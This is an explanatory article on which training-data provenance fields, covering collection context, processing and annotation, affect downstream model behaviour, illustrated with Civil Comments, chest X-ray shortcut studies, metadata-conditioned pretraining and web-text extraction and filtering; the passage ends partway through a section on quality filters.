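# Which provenance fields for training data matter for downstream use

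## What is a provenance field, and how could recording it reduce harm?

Training adjusts the numbers inside a machine-learning model until its outputs match the examples in a dataset, and those examples continue to affect the model's behaviour wherever people use it. People often use a model without having helped make the data, because they downloaded the dataset from a repository or took over a model that someone else had trained. A downstream user is anyone who trains, adapts, tests or deploys a model using data or a model that others made.

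A provenance field is a recorded fact about where a dataset came from or how it was made, such as its collection dates or the instructions annotators received. Researchers have proposed many such fields. Filling them in takes time, so it matters which ones affect a model's behavior or a downstream user's decisions.

### The parts of a dataset

Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, can serve as an example of datasets in general. It began as a commenting platform for news sites. The platform closed in 2017 and released its archive for research. According to the *civil comments* page in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, people wrote the comments between 2015 and 2017 on about 50 English-language news sites. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, later added labels for toxicity and for mentions of identity, among other things.

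Each comment, together with its accompanying information, is one instance. A label is the answer attached to an instance, which the model learns to reproduce. Here the main label describes how toxic the comment is. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual definition of toxic language, which is language rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. An annotator is a person or another model that attaches the label. VentureBeat, in *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, reported that 3 to 10 people rated each comment, with far more for some. The label is the proportion of raters who call the comment toxic, so if 7 out of 10 do, a model might learn to predict a 70% chance that a reader will find it toxic.

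Metadata is data about data, such as the date, location and shutter speed stored with a photograph (Ciston, 2025). Provenance is narrower. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which can help people judge its quality or reliability. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (2026) treats provenance as the part of metadata that concerns process. For example, the number of comments in a dataset is metadata, while the rule used to choose them is both metadata and provenance.

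### Three families of field

Provenance fields fall into three families: the context in which someone collected the data, the processing that came afterwards, and the annotation.

| Family | Field | What it would answer for a set of online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collection context | Dates | When did people write the comments, and when did someone gather them? |
| | Source | Which sites, countries and varieties of English do they come from? |
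| | Contributors | Who wrote them, as far as anyone knows? |
| | Method | Did the collector export a whole archive or search for certain words? |
| | Original purpose | What did the collector want the comments for? |
| Processing | Filtering | Which comments did the makers remove, and by what rule? |
| | Deduplication | Did repeated or near-identical comments stay in? |
| | Text extraction | What happened to links, emoji and quoted passages? |
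| | Missing values | Did the makers leave gaps or fill them, and how? |
| | Cut-off | What share of "toxic" votes makes a comment count as toxic? |
| Annotation | Annotators | How many were there, from where, and with what training? |
| | Instructions | What question, definitions and examples did they receive? |
| | Material shown | Did they see the article and the earlier comments in the thread? |
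| | Combining votes | How did the makers merge several people's answers? |
| | Model annotators | Which model supplied labels, in which version and with what prompt? |

Published lists are more detailed. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) includes the person and date for every preprocessing step, and the prompt and random seed used to produce any synthetic data (data that a model wrote or altered).

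Licence and consent fields show whether someone may use the data, but not whether the data is fit for that use. TensorFlow lists Civil Comments under CC0, a waiver that puts material in the public domain as far as the law allows, so copyright is hardly an obstacle. According to the same page, annotators who labelled a reply could not see the comment it responded to. A developer who wants to moderate heated threads thus has permission to train on labels that may not suit the task. Much policy writing on provenance is about permission. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024), for example, discusses tracing provenance as a licensing problem, because people who merge datasets often misstate the licences of the originals.

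### From a record to a decision

The case for recording fitness-related facts is a chain of four claims. First, some fact about how the data was made affects how the model behaves. Second, nobody can determine that fact from the data itself. Third, the downstream user learns it from a record. Fourth, the user then acts differently, by rejecting the dataset, relabeling it, reweighting it so that some examples count for more, testing the model where trouble is likely, or restricting where the model runs.

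Civil Comments shows how recording what annotators saw might reduce harm. A reply such as "That worked out well for you last time" is friendly under one comment and a taunt under another. Annotators who saw only the reply had to guess, and a model trained on their labels learns those guesses. TensorFlow's version of the dataset includes the earlier comment in a separate column where available, so a user could easily assume that the annotators had read it. One sentence of documentation would correct that assumption. The user could then ask people to relabel a sample of replies with the thread in view and count how many labels change. If almost none do, the missing context was harmless and documenting it made no practical difference.

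Recording a field can prevent harm in this way only if all four claims are true of that field. Sometimes the recorded fact has no effect worth knowing about. Armstrong (2026) argues in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* that identifying where data came from and determining whether it is useful for training are separate problems, but the argument is based on a small experiment whose main comparison was inconclusive.

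In other cases the user can recover the fact without a record. The UCR archive has examples of both recoverable and unrecoverable facts. It is a collection of 128 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for classifying time series, such as heart traces or power readings. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced every dataset to its source. Comparing values is enough to find the 17 datasets in which at least one test series is identical to a training series. In one of them, 67 of the 180 test series are copies. But checking whether the same person or animal appears in both the training and the test data requires knowing which subject produced each recording, and the necessary information is missing for 65 of the 128 datasets.

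The original purpose of the data can be just as invisible. Three of the UCR datasets come from an experiment on detecting bleeding in pigs, but the archive labels each recording by which pig produced it. A high score on these datasets is therefore not evidence of skill at clinical monitoring, but users couldn't discover this by inspecting the traces and their numbered classes. Swelam and colleagues had to go back to the source studies. In all, they judged that 52 datasets pose no real-world prediction problem.

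Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that provenance facts, such as how people annotated the data, cannot be deduced from the finished components and may be very hard to reconstruct later. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, likewise want careful documentation so that people don't have to guess at provenance afterwards.

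A record can also exist but give users no useful information. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen public disclosure policies, of the kind that require nutrition labels or school report cards, and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. There is little reason to expect dataset documentation to be different. Even a user who understands a record may lack the time, money or authority to act on it. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 papers with empirical findings, and concluded that direct evidence linking documentation to better governance is limited. They call the routes by which documentation might help "theories of change". The chain is also a theory of change, and each of its links needs its own evidence. The following sections first cover the effects of each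 family of field and how far a later user could detect them, then whether makers fill the fields in and whether users respond.

### Data statements and datasheets

In 2018 two groups, working in parallel, proposed a standard set of questions about machine-learning datasets. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) was written for people who build language technology and people who make policy about it. It is modeled on medicine and psychology papers, which report standard facts about participants so that, for example, a doctor can judge whether a trial's result applies to a particular patient.

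A data statement does this for a collection of speech or writing. Its headings cover:

- the reasons for choosing these texts
- the variety of language
- the speakers
- the annotators and the people who wrote their guidelines
- the situation in which people spoke or wrote
- genre and topic
- recording quality
- anything else of relevance

A dataset built from older ones includes their statements in an appendix. The long version of a statement belongs with the dataset, and any paper that uses the dataset includes a summary of 60 to 100 words.

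One of Bender and Friedman's worked examples describes about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. The collectors found the tweets using a list of contentious search terms, which they started by asking feminist Facebook groups for suggestions. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to a single Australian television show, and Islam was the dominant topic of the racist ones. The annotators included 1,065 crowdworkers, about whom little is known beyond their country of residence, and 16 experts recruited for their understanding of intersectional feminism, most of them native Danish speakers. Someone reading the tweets would soon notice the television show, but wouldn't learn the experts' backgrounds or the full list of search terms, which Bender and Friedman say very clearly shaped the kinds of hate speech in the data.

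To show how a data statement could prevent harm, they imagined a hospital in the American Midwest that builds a system to detect disease outbreaks from tweets. A hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts the system, but it performs badly there. After much searching, the developers discover that a third-party language-identification component had been trained only on edited American and British text and was discarding most of the relevant Abuja tweets as "not English". With a data statement for that component, staff in Abuja could have asked for a replacement or retraining before they switched the system on.

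The story contains every link of the chain, but it is hypothetical, and Bender and Friedman acknowledged that nobody could demonstrate the effects of data statements in advance. It also assumes that busy hospital staff would read the documentation of a minor component and draw the right inference from it, which seems to be the least certain step. Bender and Friedman also imagined a bad outcome in which conferences made data statements compulsory and some researchers might then stop making new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they could copy.

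*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) covers datasets of every kind. Its authors circulated a first draft in March 2018, revised it for about two years while testing the questions on existing datasets and with product teams at two American technology companies, and published it in 2021. A datasheet is a structured document that answers questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. One question is whether the makers kept the raw data, because a text reduced to a "bag of words", a count of its words without their order, cannot be used for any task that depends on word order.

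Datasheets have two main audiences. Dataset consumers need the information to choose suitable data and avoid misusing it, as described above. Dataset creators are supposed to benefit from answering the questions even if nobody reads the answers, because a creator who notices a problem halfway through can still fix it. This is why Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in datasheets automatically.

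The name "datasheet" comes from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In a draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) point out that all capacitors (parts that store electric charge) are described by the same idealised mathematical model, but real ones depart from it in different ways, and how much damage a departure does depends on where the capacitor is used. Similarly, the harm done by missing context in a comment dataset depends on how the dataset is used. The comparison is weaker for testing, because international standards specify tests for electronic components, whereas dataset makers, as Gebru and colleagues concede, cannot anticipate every use.

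Both proposals cover the three families unevenly. Both cover collection context in detail, but data statements have no heading for processing beyond the selection of texts, while datasheets include a group of questions on it. Data statements cover annotators more fully, including their age, native language and training. The datasheet questions cover little more than who took part in collecting the data and how much they were paid. Neither proposal has a separate question about the wording of the annotation instructions.

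### The open question

Datasheets remain the usual recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without one. Standards such as Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, and some laws also specify fields to record, but nobody has settled which fields are worth asking for.

Reuel and colleagues list two questions about this among their unsolved technical problems. The first is which licence and metadata reporting requirements would help people handle data responsibly. The second is: "What information about datasets is necessary for determining their suitability for training?" They explain that part of the difficulty is that a dataset's overall mix can be biased even if no single example is at fault, and it is unclear which measurements of the whole dataset are relevant or what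 information they require. To answer the first question, a regulator needs at least a partial answer to the second.

The essential fields will probably differ from one use to the next. A field is essential for a stated use if its absence would lead a downstream user to a worse decision, and this has to be calculated separately for each use. A developer of moderation software has to know whether the annotators of Civil Comments saw the whole thread. A linguist who studies spelling in the same comments can ignore the annotators but needs the dates and countries.

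## When does it matter where, when and why the data was collected?

Where, when and why a dataset was collected can affect a trained model in two ways, through distribution shift and shortcuts. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. If a hospital trains a model on X-rays of adults and a children's hospital adopts it, the new images show smaller bodies and different diseases, so the model may make more mistakes. It may also work well, because many differences between datasets are irrelevant to the task.

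A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose two hospitals pool their chest X-rays to train a model that detects a disease, and one of them treats much sicker patients. Its radiographers mark the left side of the body with a metal letter that looks different from the other hospital's. Associating that letter with disease reduces the model's errors during training, and the letter is easier to detect than a faint shadow on a lung, so the model learns to rely on it. The model scores well on new images from the same two hospitals because those images contain the same letters, but its score falls at a third hospital, where the letters are unrelated to who is ill.

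### A worked example with two hospitals

Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 scans, of which 30% show the disease, and hospital B contributes 1,000, of which 2% do. Together they have 320 diseased scans (300 + 20) and 1,680 healthy ones (700 + 980). Suppose also that a model uses no information from the lungs and gives every scan from A a higher score than every scan from B.

Researchers usually measure such a model by its AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased scan gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Here there are 320 × 1,680 = 537,600 possible pairs:

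| Diseased scan from | Healthy scan from | Number of pairs | Model's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 294,000 | Correct |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 19,600 | Tie |
| B | A | 14,000 | Wrong |

The pooled AUC is therefore (294,000 + ½ × 229,600) / 537,600, or about 0.76. Within each hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The model has learned nothing about the disease, but anyone who sees only the pooled figure will think it has. If the dataset has a field for the hospital, they can find the mistake by calculating the AUC separately for each one.

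For any model that reads only the hospital, and ranks the one with more disease higher, there is a simpler formula:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of diseased scans that come from A − share of healthy scans that come from A)

In the example, 93.75% of the diseased scans and 41.7% of the healthy ones come from hospital A, which again gives an AUC of 0.76. If both hospitals had the same disease rate, the shortcut would do no better than chance. If all the diseased scans came from A and all the healthy ones from B, the AUC would be 1. How much the hospital field matters depends on how strongly hospital and disease are correlated.

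### Pneumonia and COVID-19

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a more extreme version of this example in real data. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH test images solely by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

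A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the pooled test. When Zech and colleagues split the test by hospital, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on images from just one hospital scored about the same on that hospital's patients (0.802 and 0.750), so pooling the data did almost nothing to improve pneumonia detection within either hospital.

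In Indiana, which had supplied no training images, the pooled network scored 0.815. That is far below 0.931 but above the single-hospital networks' scores there (0.725 and 0.756). The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the three networks are hard to rank reliably. The shortcut clearly inflated the test result, but whether it made the model worse is less certain.

To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

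| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the two rates moved apart, the score on the pooled test rose and the score in Indiana fell. The gap between the two scores is statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets. The fall in Indiana is less certain because there are so few cases that the margins of error are wide, at about 0.55 to 0.73 for the worst result and 0.65 to 0.82 for the balanced one.

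A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal side markers, but cropping them out would not have removed the shortcut. In a typical NIH image, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A hospital field is still useful, because training the network required knowing which hospital each image came from.

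Even the hospital's name can be too coarse a provenance field. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network distinguished the two departments' scans perfectly, but the researchers noticed the difference only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% in the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The formula above gives an AUC of only 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone, because the rates are close and more than nine in ten of the scans came from the wards. The scanner field would matter far more in a hospital where intensive care had its own machine.

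The worst case is a dataset in which an image's source reveals its label. In 2020 many developers built COVID-19 datasets this way, taking positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so a model could reach an AUC of 1 just by recognising the source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset, with 408 positive images from published articles and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their models lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021).

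DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to find out which features the models were using. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions far more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues had expected a second dataset to be safer, because one research team had published all of its images and both the positive and negative ones came from the Valencia region. Models trained on it also did well on test images from the same dataset and badly on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and a record of the region alone would not have shown this difference. The researchers called for routine reporting of patient, hospital and processing details, so that medical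 experts could predict likely shortcuts and developers could correct for them.

Later work offers a partial substitute for such records. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each detect one kind of shortcut. Using them showed that image sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A developer can run this check without a provenance record, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone has thought to look for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software for screening X-ray collections before training, and lists shortcuts as one of the major reasons so few COVID-19 models were fit for clinical use.

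### Moving a model to another place

More recent studies confirm that models can fail in new places, but differ on how badly. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of neural network on each of four public X-ray collections, three American (from Boston, Stanford and NIH) and one Spanish, and tested every network on all four. Networks trained on the Spanish images had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 on other Spanish images and 0.81 to 0.83 on those from NIH, but only 0.53 to 0.65 on those from Stanford. The drop in AUC depended more on the pair of training and test collections than on the type of network.

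Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on the NIH images and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The better network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The starting values differ because the two averages cover different sets of findings.

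These results are hard to reconcile. Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained networks scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on the Stanford images, which is no better than guessing. The labels may be part of the explanation, since Chapagai and colleagues used 720 Stanford images on which several radiologists had agreed, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports. Label errors alone seem unlikely to reduce a working model to guessing, so differences in how the two teams prepared the images may also have contributed. Rafferty and Rajan also trained each network only once, and some of their results look unstable. Two closely related networks trained on Stanford images scored 0.880 and 0.543 on the same Spanish test, a difference that no one could have predicted from the names of the hospitals alone.

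A good AUC isn't enough for clinical use, because a hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the model flags a scan. With thresholds set on NIH data, Chapagai and colleagues' better network caught 42% of the NIH scans that showed edema (fluid in the lungs). With the same thresholds, it caught only one of 121 at Stanford (0.8%), even though it still ranked edema scans well, with an AUC above 0.82. Detection rates for other findings rose, such as the second network's rate for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), which went from 50% to 70%.

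Collection records give some idea of why. Where Stanford recorded these details, its patients had a median age of 62, compared with 48 at NIH, and the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 84% of its images, compared with 38% at NIH. This direction is usual for patients too ill to stand. Either field would have been a good reason to reset the thresholds, but neither would have shown that edema in particular would be missed.

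### Old data and borrowed data

Collection dates would have exposed the problem in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets. The NIH images date from 1992 to 2015 and the Spanish negative images from 2009 to 2017, all before COVID-19 existed. Every negative image was older than every positive one, so a model that could read the date would have had an AUC of 1. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the lost performance was due to time, because the hospitals and equipment changed too.

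Dates matter for text because vocabulary and facts change. Civil Comments stops in 2017, so it gives a moderation model no examples of the word "COVID-19" or the abuse that came with the pandemic. A single date range can also be misleading. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) quotes a climate dataset whose makers warn against using it to study trends near the United States' borders with Mexico and Canada. The dataset covers 1950 to 2013, but many of its weather stations do not span the whole period. If stations in warmer places opened later, the average temperature could rise with no change in the climate. A user would need the dates for each station to notice this.

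The original purpose of the data can also create a shortcut. Hospitals take X-rays to treat people, so the images contain signs of treatment as well as disease. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) by inserting a tube called a chest drain. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes an experiment in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the NIH images to detect pneumothorax. Its AUC was 0.940 on images with drains but 0.770 on images without them. The patients without drains most need a diagnosis, since doctors have usually already found the problem in the others.

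Radiologists can see a drain in an image, so a later user could in principle find this out by hand. But they would have to suspect it first and then pay someone to check thousands of images. If the documentation included one sentence stating that many patients had already begun treatment, they would know to look. Billing records raise a similar concern because a billing code shows what the hospital charged for, which may not be what the patient had.

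### Telling a language model where its text came from

Language-model developers have tested the value of source information differently, by giving it to the model. During pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Normally it is given only the text, so only the wording distinguishes a joke about a chief executive from a biography of the same person.

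Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the name of each page's website before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. With ordinary training, the model averaged 55.7 after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

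Gao and colleagues also tried labels other than website names. Another language model wrote a topic of two or three words for each page, such as "technology leader biography", and these topics worked about as well as website names, with an average of 56.6. Replacing each website name with its own random string of characters gave an average of 56.7. The benefit seems to have come from marking which documents belonged together, whatever the group was called.

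Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi reached a different conclusion about topics in May 2025 (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*). They trained a model of similar size on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages and tested full web addresses (URLs), scores for educational quality, and labels for topic and format. Only URLs sped up training, letting the model match with 60 billion tokens what ordinary training achieved with 100 billion. The advantage appeared when each test question came with five solved examples (an average score of 47.8 against 46.7) and almost vanished without them (46.9 against 46.7). Topic labels did make it easier to steer what the finished model wrote.

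In November 2025, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, from the same group, explained much of the disagreement in *Beyond URLs*. They kept the earlier set-up but made the labels more detailed. The old quality scores had only three values, because the dataset's makers had rounded them and discarded pages that scored below 3, while the new scores had two digits. The old topic and format labels came from a fixed list with 576 combinations, but a language model wrote the new ones freely.

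| Label in front of each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, written freely | 47.3 |
| Five new tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |

Models trained with either URLs or detailed quality scores reached the 100-billion-token result with 60 billion tokens, while those trained with detailed topics needed 80 billion. Gao and colleagues' topics were also free text, so it makes sense that they helped in January and that the fixed list failed in May. Combining URLs with detailed quality scores brought no lasting gain.

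Granularity doesn't explain everything. In May, Fan and colleagues also tried Gao and colleagues' exact method and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models and test software may be responsible. The effects are also small, at about one point or less. In the November table, the scores that beat ordinary training are averages of three runs, but the figure for ordinary training is identical to the one from May and appears to come from a single run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

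*MAPLE* (2026) tested whether geographic labels on news text help a model answer questions whose correct answers differ by place. It reports a modest but consistent benefit. Most of this probably comes from the URL, which often contains a country code or identifies the news outlet. The paper suggests that publication dates could similarly help with questions whose answers change over time, such as "Who is the president?" *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source in front of each training document. Their choice suggests that they considered the method worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence that the method works than a comparison with and without it would be.

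We can't learn from these experiments which fields would help a person judge risk. The random codes that worked so well in January and the five meaningless tokens would be useless to a human reader. The facts that matter most to a person are often the same for every document in a dataset, so a model can't use them to tell one document from another. For example, if nobody collected anything after 2017, a date label that gives only this limit never varies, but it might be the most important fact for someone deciding whether to adopt the dataset. The experiments also measured average scores on general tests, whereas a person assessing risk wants to know about the worst failures in one particular use.

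URLs are still worth keeping for practical reasons. They take up almost no storage space, and a person can often use them to look up a page's publisher, country and date. *MAPLE* recommends preserving geographic information that is already in the training text.

### Is a good local test enough?

One could argue that there is no need to record where, when and why data was collected. A hospital can find out whether a model works on its own patients by labeling a sample of its own scans and testing the model on them. This test measures the combined effect of every difference between the training data and the hospital's data, including differences nobody thought to record.

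The evidence strongly supports this objection. Zech and colleagues' NIH-trained network did significantly worse at Mount Sinai than at the NIH but about as well in Indiana, and a user could not have predicted exactly that from any collection record. A local test with a few dozen edema cases would have made the failure to detect edema at Stanford obvious, and the hospital could then have changed the threshold. Heat maps that show which part of an image influenced a model are a poor substitute for testing. Chapagai and colleagues found that adding a heat-map-based measure to the model's own confidence never improved the detection of wrong predictions by more than 0.011 in AUC.

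But a local test can contain the same shortcut as the training data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in new hospitals as well as old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on it will pass the test. Similarly, a pneumothorax model that relies on chest drains will score well on a hospital's past scans, because many of those patients already had drains, but it may miss untreated patients in the emergency department. To prevent this, the hospital needs a provenance field in its own test data that records whether each patient had already been treated.

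Test scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the model. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* reports that a pneumonia model's AUCs were 5% to 11% higher on outside images than on images from the study that supplied its training data. The outside set contained more images on which the human readers agreed, which were presumably easier. Chapagai and colleagues likewise suspect that cleaner labels explain the higher scores in Hanoi. A user who did not know how each test set was put together might conclude that the model works better outside the setting it was trained in.

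Rare conditions also make local testing less precise, because even a large sample may contain few cases. Zech and colleagues had 3,807 images from Indiana, more than a small clinic could easily label, but only 39 showed pneumonia, and the margin of error on the pooled network's AUC was still about ±0.07. If a clinic can afford to label only a few hundred scans, it should choose them from the patients on whom the model is most likely to fail. If it knew that the training images came mostly from younger patients who could stand, it would know to start with old and bedridden patients.

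Finally, a test requires a model, and a developer choosing between four public X-ray collections doesn't have one yet. Training networks on all four to see which works best takes much more work than reading four descriptions. At that stage, the collection record may be the only evidence available. Once the model is finished, a local test deserves more weight than any record of where the training data came from, provided the tester knows which scanner, department and stage of treatment each test image came from.

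## Which processing decisions can a later user not see in the data?

Developers rarely train on data as they collected it. They extract text from web pages, discard most of it, fill gaps, turn measurements into labels and set examples aside for testing. Some also have a model rewrite the text. A later user can detect some of this processing, for example by counting the duplicates that remain, but will find it much harder to notice what is no longer there.

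*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a typical processing sequence for text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The makers blocked unwanted web addresses, extracted the text, discarded pages that were not in English, filtered the rest for quality and removed duplicates. They removed about half the documents as non-English, 24% of the remainder as poor quality, and 12% as duplicates. They also left out Wikipedia because they expected developers to add it from a separate copy. Someone who trained on RefinedWeb alone could miss this gap unless they thought to search the page addresses for Wikipedia.

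### Text extraction

An extractor is a program that picks out the main text from a web page's HTML code and drops menus, advertisements and layout. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same pages and passed the results through identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39% passed with more than one, so the choice of extractor changed which parts of the web ended up in the dataset.

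Models trained on the three versions scored about the same on standard English tests. The researchers then trained models on a mixture in which 20% of the text came from pages containing data tables, and tested them on questions about tables.

| Extractor used on the pages with tables | Score on table questions |
|---|---|
| resiliparse | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | 3.7 |
| jusText | 1.6 |

A model trained without the extra table pages scored 1.1, so adding those pages barely helped when jusText extracted them. The jusText extractor generally deletes tables, while trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells. A user who finds few tables in a corpus can't tell whether the original pages had few or the extractor removed them.

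*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) also changed only the extractor. It replaced trafilatura with a small language model that decides which blocks of a page are main content, and the average score on 13 tests rose from 49.74% to 50.82%. That gain is modest, but the extracted text differed greatly. On the team's own benchmark, the similarity of code blocks to the originals was 0.91 with the new extractor and 0.13 with trafilatura. A developer of a coding assistant would have more reason to care about the extractor than the average score suggests.

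*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) studies the markup that shows a document's structure, such as headings and bullet points. Its main measure, the share of 8,192-token stretches that contain no such markup, was 0.889 in C4, a web corpus that Google researchers published in 2020. They kept only lines ending in a full stop or similar punctuation, which removed nearly all headings. The share was only 0.153 in a collection of PDFs that a vision model had converted to text, although a second measurement gave 0.271. The measure ignores documents shorter than one stretch, and half of C4's documents have fewer than about 244 tokens, so the C4 figure describes only its longest documents.

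Freeburg tested whether headings matter to five language models by giving them book passages in three versions. One marked the headings with symbols, another kept them as plain lines, and the third deleted them. Removing only the symbols made no measurable difference, but deleting the whole line made the prose that followed slightly harder for all five models to predict. C4's rule deleted whole lines, so it removed something that models can use. These models had already finished training, however, and Freeburg has not yet tested whether headings in the training data change what a model learns.

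Freeburg proposes adding these fields to a dataset's documentation:

- the extractor and its version
- the settings that affect the output format
- whether software read the text from an image, and which software
- the output format, such as plain text or HTML
- the share of markup-free stretches, at the lengths used in training
- the amount of markup per 10,000 tokens
- the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) used for these counts
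- the size of the sample, how it was drawn, the version of the corpus and the date

Anyone with the corpus can calculate the markup statistics, so recording them mainly saves work. Recording the extractor and its settings is more valuable because a user can't reliably infer them from the text, and the choice of extractor had a large effect on results for questions about tables. One large corpus, FinePDFs, already names the extractor for every document. Freeburg looked at nine well-known corpora or families of corpora and found no documentation that reported how much markup the text contained. Documentation templates cover only problems that someone has already noticed, and a 2026 review of documentation tools, cited by Freeburg, found no fields for extraction.

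Freeburg's own records had similar gaps. For seven of the first ten corpora, nobody recorded how or when the sample was drawn, so the original measurements can't be reproduced.

### Language and quality filters

A quality filter usually gives each document a score and discards those below a threshold. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested many filters while keeping the model and training method fixed. The best filter was a simple classifier trained to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages.

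Theוice of examples used to teach the classifier what counts as good made a large difference. With instructions and popular explanations from the forum Reddit as the good examples, models averaged 41.0 on 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With Wikipedia, they averaged 35.7, although both versions kept the top-scoring 10% of documents. Keeping 20% with the better examples lowered the score only to 38.7. A description such as "we used a classifier to keep the best 10%" would therefore leave out the more important choice. Li, Fang and colleagues could not fully explore how much scores vary between identical runs, but a gap of more than five points is probably too large to be chance.

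The best filter also depends on how much computing power the user has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared 670 million tokens of Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same sample. An English filter alone kept 28.2% of the tokens, and the full DataComp-LM procedure kept 2.1%. The smallest models did better when trained on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes through the data.

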